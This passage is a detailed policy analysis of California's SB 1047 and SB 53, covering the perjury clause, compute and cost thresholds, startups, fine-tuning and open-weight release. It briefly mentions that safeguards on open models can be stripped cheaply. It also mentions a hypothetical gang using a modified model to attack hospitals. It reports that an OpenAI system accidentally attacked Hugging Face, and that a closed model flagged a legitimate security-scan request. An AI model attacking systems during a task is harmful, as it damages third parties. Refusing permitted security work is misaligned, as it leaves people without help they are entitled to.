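Ng raised a related concern in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The bill required protections that were "appropriate" to a model's risks, but leading researchers disagreed about what those were, so he asked how developers were supposed to comply. He called this "scary" for them, because perjury could lead to fines and even jail time. An officer who believed the company's protections were appropriate would not have been lying, though it is more uncomfortable to swear that you have met a vague standard than a clear one.

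Brookings acknowledged the worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, but replied that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. Even so, an investigation can be expensive and humiliating even if it comes to nothing. Only the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047, but perjury is an ordinary crime, so elected county district attorneys could have brought charges too. The maximum sentence for perjury is four years.

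The prediction about defensive lists is also plausible. Perjury law punishes false statements but not excessive ones, so an officer who was unsure about a risk would have been safer including it. a16z cited research by Joost Impink and colleagues, which found that beyond a certain point, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. But those analysts had to read reports from many companies, while the state would have received only a few certificates. Companies also pad their disclosures to avoid civil lawsuits, so removing the perjury clause would not have fully solved the problem.

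Another possible side effect, which a16z did not mention, is that some officers may prefer to know less if they are criminally liable only for what they know. SB 1047 limited this by requiring companies to test their models and requiring the signing officer to describe what he or she had reviewed. An officer could still have discouraged colleagues from putting awkward estimates in writing.

### What happened under Sarbanes-Oxley

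Congress created a similar duty for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify that its financial reports fairly present its condition. An officer can get up to 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, or up to 20 for doing so willfully. Both maximums are much longer than California's maximum for perjury.

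Prosecutors have seldom used this provision, and they have other fraud laws to use instead. The best-known case involved HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. In 2003, its founder, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive charged under the act. Several former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, including Weston Smith, who admitted to false certification. Scrushy said that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. Even with insiders cooperating, prosecutors could not convince the jury that he knew about it, and jurors acquitted him on every count in 2005.

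A law that deters people would also lead to few prosecutions, so rare prosecutions don't prove that a law has no effect. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated accounting estimates less but increasingly improved their figures by changing real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that several measures of risk-taking fell at American companies compared with foreign ones. This gives a16z's prediction some support. But the act also changed the rules for boards, auditors and internal controls, and neither study separates the effect of those changes from the effect of the threat of prison.

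The comparison is also imperfect because financial accounts mostly describe past events, which investigators can check against bank records, while SB 1047's certificates would have contained forecasts of events that had never happened. Proving that an officer had lied about a forecast would probably have been even harder, but honest officers would also have found it harder to be sure they were safe from prosecution.

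a16z was right that officers would have faced some criminal risk under the July text, and their fear of prosecution might have done some harm. But a16z gave little reason to think the harm would be large. A company that could spend $100 million on training a model could afford a lawyer to help one executive write an honest certificate.

### After the clause was gone

Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) said in August that the amendments had removed criminal penalties. Fortune reported that the bill now had a civil penalty for lying to the government instead. This was a little too simple, because the enrolled bill still required harm or imminent danger before a developer could be fined. If a false statement endangered nobody, the attorney general would have had to seek an injunction or rely on other state law.

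The enrolled bill created no crime, so the warning was out of date by the time Newsom had to decide. An officer could still have gone to jail for defying a court order or committing fraud, as an officer of any company can.

Opponents seem to have mostly dropped the warning about criminal charges by then, although they kept repeating the other three. The Chamber of Progress page still warns of prison for developers, but it is undated and quotes the requirement to send certificates to the Frontier Model Division, so it describes a version of the bill from before the August amendments.

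SB 53 also relies on civil penalties. Its ban on false or misleading statements exempts only those that were both made in good faith and reasonable, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so a company can break this law without lying. The officer who left out the power grid risk would not have committed perjury under SB 1047 if they honestly thought it was remote. Under SB 53, the company could still have to pay up to $1 million if the omission was misleading and the officer's judgment was unreasonable. SB 53 therefore covers more mistakes than the perjury clause did, but those mistakes don't carry prison time.

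## Would startups have been covered?

Opponents kept warning about startups after they had mostly stopped warning about jail. They made three claims: that SB 1047 covered ordinary startups, that it covered heavily funded startups, and that cheaper computing would soon bring many more companies under it. The final text contradicts the first claim, at least for direct duties, and supports the second. The third is harder to judge because falling computing prices and rising budgets would have opposite effects on the number of companies covered.

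### What it cost to reach the threshold

A newly trained model had to pass two tests before SB 1047 covered it: more than 10^26 operations, and more than $100 million of computing power. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for the leading AI chips of 2024. In an hour it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a model at the threshold needs

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

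Reaching the compute threshold would take about 32,000 chips running day and night for three months. That would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and $97 million at $1.40. Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a model just over the compute threshold would have been covered only if the price was above about $1.44 per chip-hour.

An ordinary startup would fall far below the bill's compute threshold. If it spent $5 million on computing power at $2 per chip-hour, it could train a model with 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the threshold.

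SB 1047 would have based a model's training cost on average cloud prices, not on what the developer paid. A startup with a steep discount could therefore have been covered after spending less than $100 million. If it paid $1.20 per chip-hour when the average was $2, a model at the $100 million threshold would have cost it $60 million. This would have affected few companies, but some might have been startups, since cloud providers sometimes give promising customers discounts.

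Founders had more reason to worry in the spring of 2024, when the bill had no cost floor and could cover a cheap model that performed as well as a very large one. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that some went public with their objections because they felt Wiener's office had not taken them seriously. Wiener insisted that the bill would affect only the companies with the most resources. That fairly described the bill's aim, but the text did not guarantee it until it gained a cost floor in June.

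### Startups with very large investments

In its August 2 letter, a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless". It wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than that on training, and that several companies it had funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

The bill counted only the computing power used to train a single model. A startup also has to spend the money it raises on staff, failed experiments, other models and the computers that serve its customers. Mistral, a French startup whose investors include a16z, had raised several hundred million dollars before it released its first large model, but trained that model at a small fraction of the threshold.

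The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many well-known models. The table applies the same chip speed and $2 price to some of Epoch's mid-2025 estimates.

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Over both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | $639 million | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | $208 million | Probably |
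| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | $89 million | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million | No |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | $14 million | No |

Some of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". When it estimates compute from a model's test scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could have been over the threshold too. Mistral and Inflection AI are far enough below the threshold that errors of that size would not put them over it.

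a16z was still right that some startups would have been covered. Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, came from a company less than two years old. Anthropic was founded in 2021. SB 1047 had no exemption for a company's age, number of employees or revenue, so a new company with enough money would have had the same duties as Google. Supporters who described the bill as a law for "Big Tech" left this out. Whether it is an objection is another matter, since a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train is no less dangerous because its developer is new.

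### Adapting someone else's model

Most AI startups build on other companies' models instead of training large models themselves, and a16z's broadest claim was about these startups. The firm wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings listed this among the misrepresentations of the bill and said the firm had misconstrued the definition of "developer".

On the narrow point about cost, a16z had read the bill correctly. The law firm Orrick (2024) described the same wording on July 19. A newly trained model was covered only if it met both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, but a fine-tuned version of a covered model needed to meet only a compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

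a16z went wrong in the next step. The July text set no minimum for changes other than fine-tuning, so even a trivially altered copy of a covered model counted as a derivative. From this the firm concluded that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the duties fell on developers, and making a derivative did not make someone a developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a person became one only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one with enough computing power. A startup that connected a covered model to its customer database would have had no duties as a result.

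The compute threshold for fine-tuning was also high. At the same chip speed, 3 × 10^25 operations take 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 each. Hardly any startup spends that much on adapting a model. The July text had two weaknesses, though. The $42 million would have kept falling as computing got cheaper, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the compute threshold itself. a16z complained that the division would have too much discretion. This was exaggerated for new models, because the division could not change the $100 million floor, but reasonable for fine-tuning.

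The August amendments dealt with both problems by adding a $10 million spending floor for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. At $2 per chip-hour, the floor made no immediate difference, because anyone who reached the compute threshold would have spent four times that much. It would have mattered once the price fell below 48 cents per chip-hour.

A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered model to draft insurance reports could use about 1.4 × 10^24 operations at $2 per chip-hour, which is 5 percent of the fine-tuning threshold. It would not initially have been a developer under either the July text or the enrolled one. Under the July text, the same spending would have made it a developer once computing became about 21 times cheaper. That would have taken almost nine years if prices halved every two years, in line with the version of Moore's law that a16z cited, or less if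 the division had lowered the threshold. Under the enrolled text, spending $2 million would never have made the startup a developer.

Calvin also explained that a startup may not know how much other people fine-tuned an open-weight model before the startup downloaded it. The August amendments protected startups in this position by making clear that only their own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold.

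The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote in July that no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover. The bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models, so it would not have applied to a startup fine-tuning a Llama model in 2024, however much the startup spent.

### Losing a supplier

A startup with no duties under the bill could still have depended on a company that had them. a16z warned that startups "may suddenly lose access" to a model if the attorney general had it shut down. The August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown orders, but a court could still have issued an injunction against a dangerous model.

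An injunction against a model would have been a real burden on startups that relied on it, and the cost floors did not protect them from this. A startup that had built its whole product on one model might have had to move to another within days, then test everything again. But injunctions would probably have been rare, and startups already face a similar risk because suppliers retire models and change their terms for commercial reasons.

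Startups were more worried that a developer might not publish its model's weights at all. Bloomberg Law reported the fear that companies like Meta would close their models and leave startups that can't afford to train their own "with nothing". How likely that was depends on how far a developer would have been held responsible for other people's modifications.

Other indirect effects look smaller. Developers might have raised prices to pay for audits, but they could have spread that cost over very many customers. They might also have set stricter terms on how customers could use a model. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, mentions one direct duty for companies that were neither developers nor operators of computing clusters: contractors and subcontractors of a covered developer could not retaliate against whistleblowers. A ten-person startup labeling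 data for OpenAI could have had that duty.

### What compliance would have cost small firms

a16z gave no figure for the outside lawyers it said startups would need, and as an investor in AI startups it had an interest in making the burden sound heavy. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", and gave no figure either. Nobody could measure the cost, because no company ever had to comply.

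For a startup below the thresholds, the direct cost would have been a lawyer's fee for confirming that the bill didn't apply.

### Would cheaper computing have brought in many more companies?

a16z predicted that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year". It called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups.

The firm's starting count should have been zero, not at least three. It said that Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4 were already over the threshold, but it had compared the total compute used to train them with the lower threshold for fine-tuning. None of them was a fine-tuned version of a covered model.

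The forecast also didn't account for falling computing prices, which increase the size a model must reach to meet the cost floor. The table shows the smallest new model that SB 1047 would have covered at different prices, ignoring inflation. A faster chip at the same hourly price has the same effect as a cheaper one.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest covered model |
|---|---|---|
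| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.25 | $17 million | 5.8 × 10^26 operations |

With a compute threshold alone, a startup that spends $20 million on a model would eventually be covered as compute became cheaper. The cost test keeps that startup exempt, and Brookings wrote that it was added for this reason. a16z was warning that the bill would cover more and more companies, but Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, worried that it would cover fewer. He argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change would make the law weaker over time instead of stricter, and he expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that same year.

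Both of them could have been partly right, because training budgets have been rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The $100 million floor therefore went from almost a quarter of its spending for a year to about one day's worth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive known training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Adjusting the floor for inflation would not have kept up with this growth.

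The cost floor therefore answers the argument about cheaper computing, but a law with that floor could still come to cover more than a handful of companies if investors keep giving enormous sums to more of them. Those companies would each be spending over $100 million on a single model, however, and would be much easier to regulate than the group a16z described.

### How many models and companies are over the line?

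In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had yet passed 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3 that month. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two such models by April. The number grew much more slowly than a16z expected, although going from zero to two in a year shows an upward trend.

Forecasters expect the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to rise steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such notable models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028.

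These projections are hard to check in late 2026 because developers publish so little about their training runs. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is barely more than Grok-3's, even though training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Secrecy probably explains some of the gap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests the gap also exists because the big companies have put much of their computing power into experiments and more efficient training methods.

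The number of companies matters more for this warning than the number of models, and it is much smaller. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* named the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Given how much they spend, all five have almost certainly trained a model that meets both of SB 1047's tests for coverage. A few other companies may have too. Anthropic and xAI are the young companies on the list, and both have been well funded.

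The projections also leave out the cost floor. If the price of computing halved every two years from $2 in 2024, a model would need almost 6 × 10^26 operations to be covered in 2030, and many of the 200 models in Epoch AI's projection might fall short. The number of models that come close to the largest one is a better guide to how many companies will have giant budgets. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and its other scenarios have 3 and 56. a16z's forecast hadn't come true two years after the letter, but it still could if AI investment spreads very widely.

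### A revenue test instead

The argument about cheaper computing fits SB 53 better than SB 1047 because SB 53 has no minimum training cost. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that SB 53 could cover more developers as computing improves. SB 53 instead protects startups through its $500 million revenue test.

SB 1047 would have applied in full to a startup that had raised $2 billion, spent $300 million training a model and had $50 million in revenue. Under SB 53, the same startup is a frontier developer but not a large one. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that it still has to publish a transparency report for each new model. It also has to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a published framework for managing catastrophic risk. LexBlog concluded that SB 53's thresholds probably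 limit the law to "global-scale tech corporations". That is about right for the heavier duties, but the lighter ones also apply to startups like this one.

SB 53's revenue test burdens new companies less than a cost test would, but it misses the case Newsom's working group had warned about, a small company with a powerful model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered such a company, because it counted spending on computing power instead of revenue. SB 53 does count the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't stay below the threshold by putting its AI research in a small subsidiary.

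The startup that spends $2 million adapting another company's model is even less likely to be covered by SB 53 than by SB 1047. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, and a company becomes a frontier developer only if it itself uses, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations.

California is still deciding how to apply these rules, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces.

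In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks made the same argument about a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. That much computation costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many startups can afford. Epoch AI had already found 33 models over that threshold by mid-2025, including some from Mistral and Inflection AI. If the draft has no cost or revenue test, Sacks has a much better case than a16z had against SB 1047.

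## Would open release of models have ended?

Many startups build on weights that a larger company publishes for free, so SB 1047 could have hurt them without covering them. Opponents argued that the larger companies might stop publishing weights because a developer can't shut down a model that strangers have downloaded and might be liable for what the strangers do with it. Wiener's amendments solved the shutdown problem but only narrowed the liability, so releasing the weights of a covered model would still have carried extra legal risk. But the bill would probably have covered few, if any, of the open-weight models that companies released in the two years after the veto.

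### Could developers shut down models they had released?

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," and its definition of that term changed three times between the spring and the final vote.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Did it include downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 text | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Possibly, since "a person" could be anyone |
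| June 5 text | The same, but only on computers held by the developer or the operator of a large computing cluster, with an exception for some licenses | Mostly not |
| June 20 text, unchanged in the July 3 text | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Unclear |
| Enrolled text | Training, and any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer" | No |

The April wording of the shutdown requirement, which stayed in the bill until June 5, was a serious problem for open models because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The AI Alliance wanted legislators to work out how a shutdown could apply to open models before they passed such a rule. The early exemption would have freed a developer from the requirement, but the AI Alliance thought few models, if any, would qualify, because fine-tuning could add almost any dangerous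 ability.

The June 5 exception covered models under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", which roughly means a license anyone can accept without negotiating. Open models usually have such licenses. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the exception as an answer to open-source developers' worries, but the California Chamber of Commerce called it "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

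The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the definition needed work and rewrote it. The committee wanted developers to build the shutdown capability into the hardware they used, not into the model, and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". But the new wording had the gap that Brookings later pointed out, because it did not limit "a covered model" to models under the developer's control.

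This left two possible readings. Under the first, the developer did not have to be able to stop a downloaded copy, because the bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives and a downloaded one was arguably a derivative outside the developer's control. Under the second, "a covered model" meant the model wherever it was running. Courts often assume that legislators had a reason for putting a limit in one line and leaving it out of the line above, which supports the second reading. The first is probably right, because the second would make the limit on derivatives pointless for unmodified copies. Still, a company about to publish weights it could never recall might reasonably have wanted more certainty.

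Wiener wrote on July 1 that the recent amendment had made the limit "crystal clear", but he had to amend it again in August. He also believed that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled, which is hard to reconcile with the April text. Brookings also gave earlier versions too much credit when it wrote that they had "unambiguously" required developer control.

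In her August 6 article, Li warned that every model over the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. Marcus replied that the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. His was the better reading of the July text. Li's reading of the shutdown duty was defensible, but her fear of deletion was less so. According to the Assembly committee's June summary, a court could order whoever had broken the law to delete a model, but the bill gave developers no power to erase other people's copies.

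Stanford law professor Mark Lemley was still citing the difficulty of an effective "off switch" in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, although the August amendments had settled the matter. He also said that developers can't track the changes people make to open models, which was a better objection because the final bill still required reasonable care to make the actions of derivatives traceable "to the extent reasonably possible".

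In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz pointed out a drawback of the exception for released models. If one became so dangerous that people needed to shut it down, nobody could.

### Who was responsible for modified copies?

Safeguards are easy to strip from an open-weight model. According to Brookings, removing them from the leading open models of 2024 took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes of work. The final bill's requirements for testing and reasonable care were meant to cover these altered copies too, as was its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

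The July text prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The enrolled text changed "can" to "will". This was a real concession, because almost any capable model can contribute to a disaster under some circumstances.

The original developer of a model should stop being responsible for it once a fine-tuner has changed it enough. According to Brookings, the May 16 version of the bill set no threshold for this. The June 5 version set one at 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model, and the June 20 version changed it to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, that was only 3 percent of the original compute, which was much better for its developer. The $10 million cost floor in the August version protected fine-tuners but was worse for original developers, who were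 meant to stay responsible for models fine-tuned for less than that. As computing gets cheaper, $10 million buys more fine-tuning, so this responsibility would grow.

The developer of a model just over the threshold would have been responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. The Assembly committee doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety after so much fine-tuning, writing that it was "not clear that this is possible". OpenAI had said that its models' behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to a leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee gave the state a way to update the compute thresholds but left developers responsible for the fine-tuning.

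The words "materially enabled" narrowed this responsibility, but the bill did not define them. The spring versions had counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee removed that test in June because it excused too much. For example, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could have argued that anyone can pick up a knife. Adding "materially" in August brought back part of the idea behind the test.

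Mowshowitz took the phrase to mean a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway. The two tests can lead to different rulings. If a model shortens the preparations for an attack from three years to three months, it has made a large contribution, even though a patient attacker might have succeeded without it. A court would have had to decide which test to use.

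The exclusion for publicly accessible information might have helped developers more as open models improved. Information could count as public if it was available from smaller models, but not if it was available only from covered models or their derivatives. If a free model below the thresholds gave an ordinary person the same instructions as a covered model, the covered model's developer could have argued that the instructions were already public. This argument would not have worked if the developer's model had carried out the attack itself.

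### An attack with a modified model

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model and publishes the weights. An extortion gang spends $500 on fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards. The gang then connects the model to hacking tools and has it attack hospital networks across California, causing $800 million in damage.

To win a fine from the developer, the attorney general would have had to show, in a civil court, that:

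1. The company had trained a covered model, and the gang had not done enough fine-tuning to become the responsible developer instead.
2. The company had broken one of its duties, most likely by failing to take reasonable care against attacks of this kind.
3. That failure had caused harm.

The company's lawyers could have contested the first step, which seems easy, by citing the drafting error that left cheaply fine-tuned copies out of the definition of derivatives. The state could have replied that the gang's copy was a derivative under a separate clause because the gang had combined it with other software, or that the original model had materially enabled the attack.

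Most of the trial would probably have been about the company's tests. If the company had removed the safeguards itself before release, given the model hacking tools and found that the model could not break into a well-defended network, it would have had a good defense, even though the model later succeeded. If it had tested only the version with safeguards, its defense would have been weak, because its protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications. And if its own staff had watched the modified model break into a copy of a hospital network, the company would have struggled to explain why it published the weights.

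The company could also have argued that its mistake made no difference. If the gang could have done equal damage with another free model, the release might not have materially enabled the attack.

The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $20 million. The state could also have sought damages, which might have been far larger.

If the gang had instead spent $15 million on fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have become the developer of a new covered model. Mowshowitz wrote that the fine-tuner would then be responsible for the result. That is mostly right, but the original developer still had to address in its protocol the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model, and it could have been at fault if it didn't.

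### Would companies have stopped publishing weights anyway?

The same rules would have applied to open and closed models, but developers of open models would have found them harder to meet, because a developer that publishes weights can't ban a customer or add safeguards later.

Li's argument about academic research is strongest on open release. Students and researchers had no duties under the bill, but they depend on companies that give models away. A company that earns little from a free model might decide that releasing it isn't worth even a small risk of a huge lawsuit. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng predicted that some developers would "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". He also worried about open-source teams with no revenue to pay for auditors and lawyers.

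Some details of the critics' case were weaker. Ng quoted a clause about protecting "all covered model derivatives" from misuse but left out the next words, "controlled by the developer". The omission made the duty look much broader than it was. Li expected the bill to cover academic models if public investment in AI grew. It would have covered a private university that spent over $100 million on computing power for one model, but it defined a developer as a "person" and seems to have left government bodies out of that definition.

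Supporters had two main replies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarized Wiener's view that the bill would encourage developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the people who build on their models. A developer might, for example, remove material about dangerous pathogens from the training data, which is harder to undo than training the model to refuse questions about them. Brookings argued that the risk of a jury finding an open release unreasonable mattered only if existing negligence law did not already lead to the same result.

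An AI safety law should stop a company from publishing a model that could help kill thousands of people. The harm would have come from companies withholding safe models on the advice of nervous lawyers, and nobody on either side estimated how many such models there would be. A law can discourage open release without anyone intending it to, so The Nation (2024) didn't answer the question by calling it "malarkey" that the bill was almost designed to end open source.

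### Would the bill have covered recent open models?

The AI Alliance wrote that an early version of the bill seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". Open models have improved greatly since then, mostly without reaching 10^26 operations. The estimates in the table are from Epoch AI, except the one for Kimi K3, which is a rough calculation explained below.

| Model and date | Developer | Weights published? | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
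|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | Meta | Yes | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | DeepSeek | Yes | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | No | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500% |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | OpenAI | Yes | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Alibaba | No | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Moonshot AI | Yes | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
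| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Yes | About 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). That month, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the model just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so to reach the threshold Moonshot would have needed about

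10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used 40 trillion for Kimi K3, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Later stages of training would add to this, but they would have to use three times that amount to bring the model up to the threshold. Moonshot says the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

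So SB 1047 probably would not have covered one of the most capable open models in the world. This counts against the AI Alliance's prediction of a freeze, but it also supports Newsom's complaint that the bill would miss dangerous models because they were too small.

The answer would have been different under the spring text, which also covered smaller models that performed as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Kimi K3 would almost certainly have met that test, and several of the smaller open models in the table might have too. The AI Alliance's warning was therefore much more reasonable when it was written than when the bill reached Newsom.

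### Who opened and closed their models after the veto?

Meta was the leading American advocate of releasing model weights openly in 2024. On July 30, 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without publishing the weights.

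OpenAI moved toward open release in 2025. In January, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. On August 5 it released gpt-oss-120b, one of its first open-weight language models since 2019, and said it wanted people around the world to build on American open models. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. SB 1047 would have required similar tests for covered models, and OpenAI was able to run such tests and still release the model openly.

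Zuckerberg's statement and OpenAI's release came within a week of each other, long after SB 1047 was vetoed and before SB 53 passed. California law can't easily explain why the two companies went in opposite directions. Their stated reasons were safety and competition, and Meta may also have wanted to earn more from models that were very expensive to train.

Chinese companies keep some models closed too. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but not those of the larger Qwen3-Max two months later. It would be a mistake to treat SB 1047 or its veto as the reason companies closed or opened models afterward.

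### What Chinese models change

SB 1047 probably could not have ended open release everywhere, because Chinese companies also release open models. The bill applied to foreign developers that did business in California, but the state would have had trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing. If American companies had stopped publishing, startups and criminals could have turned to Chinese weights. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyberattack and defense skills.

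Open models have already been useful to defenders. Ng wrote in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that when an OpenAI system accidentally attacked Hugging Face, closed models failed to help with the defense, and Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 instead. Ng's own team had a similar problem when a closed model's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan.

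The risks have also become more concrete. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Such attacks are far less serious than $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, but SB 1047's tests were meant to detect this kind of ability.

No major developer appears to have publicly named SB 53 as a reason for withholding weights. This is only weak evidence against the warning, partly because companies don't always give their legal reasons. SB 53 also lacks the duty of care and the ban on risky releases that worried open-source developers, and its threshold leaves out all the open-weight models in the table.

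## Would AI companies have left California?

Many opponents of SB 1047 predicted that AI companies worried about liability for their models would leave California. Leaving would have made sense only if it freed a company from the bill, and supporters and opponents disagreed about whether it would.

### Would moving have helped?

Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would create "a massive incentive" to take AI development elsewhere. a16z also thought a developer could avoid the bill by moving, but Wiener disagreed because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state.

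a16z was right that the text did not require any connection to California. The California Legislature did not mention a place in its definition of a developer. California's privacy law, which Wiener cited as a precedent, expressly applies to companies that do business in the state. New York's legislators also put a limit in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in 2025, which covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Wiener was really predicting how courts would apply SB 1047, though he presented this as what the bill said.

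The missing limit would not have made leaving easier. Read literally, the bill applied even to a developer in Texas that had never had a customer in California. A court would almost certainly have rejected that reading, because the Constitution doesn't let a state sue a company in the state's own courts if the company has no real connection to the state. The court would then have had to decide which connections were enough.

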